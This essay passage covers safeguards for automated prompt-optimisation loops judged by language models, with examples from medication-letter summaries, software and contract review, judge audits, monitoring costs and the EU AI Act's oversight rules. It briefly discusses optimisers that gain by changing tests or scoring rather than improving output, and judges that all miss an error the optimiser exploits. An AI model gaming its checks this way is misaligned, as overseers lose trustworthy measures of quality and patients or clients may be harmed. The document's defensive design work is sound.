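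That may be the better choice even before optimisation. If pharmacists label 100 good and 100 bad summaries to measure the judge's error rates, the 95% confidence interval for the share of good summaries is about 89% to 100%, however many summaries the judge marks. If they instead mark 200 random summaries and ignore the judge, the interval is about 91% to 97%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a similar result for chat answers, where none of seven judges beat human marking alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. The medication judge is more useful for choosing which summaries a pharmacist should read.

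### Google's audit for judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google recommends. Teams run the judge several times on the same output and treat large swings in its scores as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. They compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also use several judges, either giving each a single criterion or having at least two models score the same output. Microsoft recommended nearly the same checks in January 2026, covering self-consistency, agreement with people and agreement between models.

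The comparison with experts is the most valuable part, and the correction for chance matters a great deal. The medication judge agrees with the pharmacists on 94.1% of summaries before optimisation. A judge that approved everything would agree on 94.6%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

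Kappa is 0 for the judge that approves everything and 0.49 for the medication judge. After optimisation, the medication judge's kappa falls to 0.08, so if the practices audited it only once, at the start, their results would be badly out of date.

The stability test is cheap and can reveal unclear criteria, but a judge that approves "once daily" every time would pass it perfectly.

Google also suggests that teams can use consensus between models to spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because judges share errors. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops a group of similar models from outvoting the rest, but if the optimiser finds a kind of mistake that every judge misses,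 the judges will go on agreeing while quality falls.

### Changes to prompts, code and tests

An optimiser should be able to edit the prompt but not the tests, labels, rubric or scoring program, since it is often easier to change how summaries are scored than to improve them. Ordinary file permissions can enforce this. Code can also limit the size of each edit and add cases that a system could pass only by cheating, as Wahi did.

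Deletions from the prompt deserve the most attention. A long prompt may say in one place that the summary must list stopped medicines, and an edit described as "removes repetition" could delete that line. A second model can list what each edit removes and which harms it might affect. A pharmacist then needs to read only the edits that might affect a listed harm, although the second model may miss some of them. Code that sends the pharmacist every edit to certain protected lines would reduce that risk.

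Changes to the judge need the same care. In the Netflix system that FORSMILE describes, another model rewrites the judge's rubric when the judge makes a mistake. A person has to approve the new rubric before it takes effect, and staff can quickly restore the previous one. The practices should change the judge and the summarising prompt one at a time, because if they change both on the same night, they can't tell which change caused a rise in the pass rate.

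### Release and monitoring

The last version a loop produces is often not its best. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose training data for small language models over five rounds. The agents could see the scores on one set of tests, and the researchers checked the models on another. In seven of nine set-ups, the highest visible score came before the last round. Random fluctuation alone would produce about the same result, since the best of five random scores comes last one time in five. Safeguards should therefore include keeping every version and choosing among them.

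The agents also raised scores in some subjects at the expense of others. In one set-up, the version with the best visible score gained 14.8 points in medicine and 12.6 in programming on the hidden tests, but lost 4.3 in mathematics. A new medication prompt could get better at listing stopped medicines but worse at giving dose frequencies, so the practices have to compare it with the old prompt separately for each harm.

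Strict limits require a lot of evidence. If the practices will accept a wrong dosing frequency in at most one summary in 1,000, then by the rule of three they need about 3,000 correctly checked letters without such an error. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours of a pharmacist's time. If the practices can't spare that time, they can restrict how staff use the summaries. Staff could use them to decide which letters are urgent, for example, and copy every dose from the letter itself.

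The practices also need to decide what to do with a summary that the judge rejects. Netflix discards doubtful explanations by default, which does little harm because viewers can manage without them. A practice can't discard a medication letter, so if the judge rejects its summary, a person has to read the letter in full.

After release, the mix of letters can change even if the prompt doesn't. A hospital may adopt a new template, or doctors may start prescribing a new drug. Code can detect both changes and send the affected letters to a pharmacist, while a random sample of letters covers changes that nobody anticipated. At Netflix, people mark about 300 explanations a week and recalibrate the judge if its ratings have moved away from theirs.

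During Netflix's trials, the system wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. By the rule of three, even if a random sample of 300 contained no misleading explanations, there could still be about 3,000 in every 300,000. Netflix hasn't published figures on how much its checks improved the results.

### Software and contract review

Software has much better deterministic checks than medicine. A script can run tests, search for exposed passwords and block a change that would delete records. Safeguards might need to rule out lost customer data, a security hole or a wrong bill.

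A program can run and still do the wrong thing. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn written planning problems into code for optimisation software. More of its failures came from code that ran but solved the wrong problem than from code that didn't work. Three rounds of self-correction fixed 66.7% of the errors the software could detect but only 21.4% of those in which the code misrepresented the problem.

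Zhou and colleagues trained a specialised judge on correct and incorrect programs and used it to guide a search for better solutions. On one set of industrial problems, accuracy rose from 47.6% with a plain prompt to 64.3%, but more than a third of the solutions were still wrong. An engineer who knows what the program is for therefore has to approve the tests and read any change that affects billing or access to data.

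Software developers can often reduce the harm from a faulty change by releasing it to 1% of users first and reversing it if something breaks. But they can't undo the leak of a password or the deletion of a record that has no backup, so changes that could cause either need approval in advance.

In contract review, the harms might be a missed renewal date, an unlawful clause or a confidential document sent to the other side. Code can check that every passage the system quotes appears in the contract and calculate notice dates. It can also search for mandatory clauses if a lawyer maintains a list for each jurisdiction. Such a search might have caught the missing tax clauses in one of Wahi's contracts. A second judge can look for clauses that seem to contradict each other.

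A lawyer has to decide whether a contract clause breaks a company's policy, and two lawyers may disagree, so the label should record who decided and why. Labels also go out of date when the law changes, so the company may have to relabel its cases even if the model and prompt haven't changed. A missed clause may do no visible harm until a dispute arises years later. Complaints would come too late to serve as monitoring, so the company has to depend on lawyers reading a regular sample.

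### What official rules require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and access to public benefits. High-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices that other EU safety laws already regulate, must comply from 2 August 2028. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026 (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

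A medication summariser could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, while a company's own contract reviewer probably isn't. The classification depends on the intended use, so the practices would need legal advice.

*Article 14* requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and detect anomalies. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, they must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system. These requirements match several points in the table, especially monitoring and the judge's error rates, since a pharmacist can't understand the system's limitations without knowing how many errors the judge misses.

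The article leaves two gaps for automated loops. It concerns oversight during use, so it doesn't by itself require anyone to review the edits a loop made before release, though other parts of the Act cover testing and risk management. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but explaining the bias to people only slightly reduced their errors in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

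Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee an AI system, but it doesn't set acceptable error rates.

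### Do the checks cancel the savings?

Requiring many human checks could cancel out the time saved by using a language-model judge. If the practices receive 1,000 letters a week and a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each summary, checking them all takes 50 hours. Marking 200 summaries after each round of optimisation takes 10 hours, so a loop that ran one round every night would need 70 hours of marking a week, more than checking every summary.

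The objection is convincing for a loop that runs every night, but much weaker for one that runs four times a year and needs 40 hours of marking a year. The practices could also stop optimising once the prompt works well enough. They would then run another round only if they expected an improvement worth ten hours of a pharmacist's time, which many small edits won't bring.

Everyday review can also take much less time than reading everything. Before optimisation, the judge rejects 70 of the 1,000 summaries, including 32 of the 54 bad ones. Reading those 70, plus 50 approved summaries chosen at random, takes six hours and finds about 33 bad summaries. Reading 120 summaries chosen at random from all 1,000 would find about six.

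The practices can then spend extra time where a mistake would do the most damage. Code can pick out letters that mention methotrexate, insulin or warfarin, and if there are 80 a week, checking them all adds four hours at most. The random sample is still necessary because the code will miss a misspelt drug name and the pharmacist's list may leave out a dangerous drug. When estimating the overall error rate, the practices must adjust for having checked a larger share of the risky letters.

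More accurate judges waste less of the reviewers' time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor MagicSchool's AI products, which millions of teachers use. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct, so an analyst had to read about 167 to find one real failure. The company then required several runs of a judge to agree before raising a flag, chose a suitable model for each judge and softened the rubrics. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures.

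That test doesn't cover subtle failures, and requiring agreement between runs can hide them. If a judge notices a wrong frequency in 70% of its runs, and three independent runs must all notice it before it is flagged, only 34% of those errors are flagged. The practices could accept missing that many style errors, but for doses they would do better to tolerate more false alarms.

A few human labels can also help a lot. The correction that AICET tested needed only five labelled datasets to reduce its maximum error to 1.2%, though the generators weren't optimised against the judges.

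Sometimes the checks will take more time than the loop saves. If a pharmacist has to compare every dose with the letter anyway, a summary may save very little time, and the practices may be better off without it for that part of the work.
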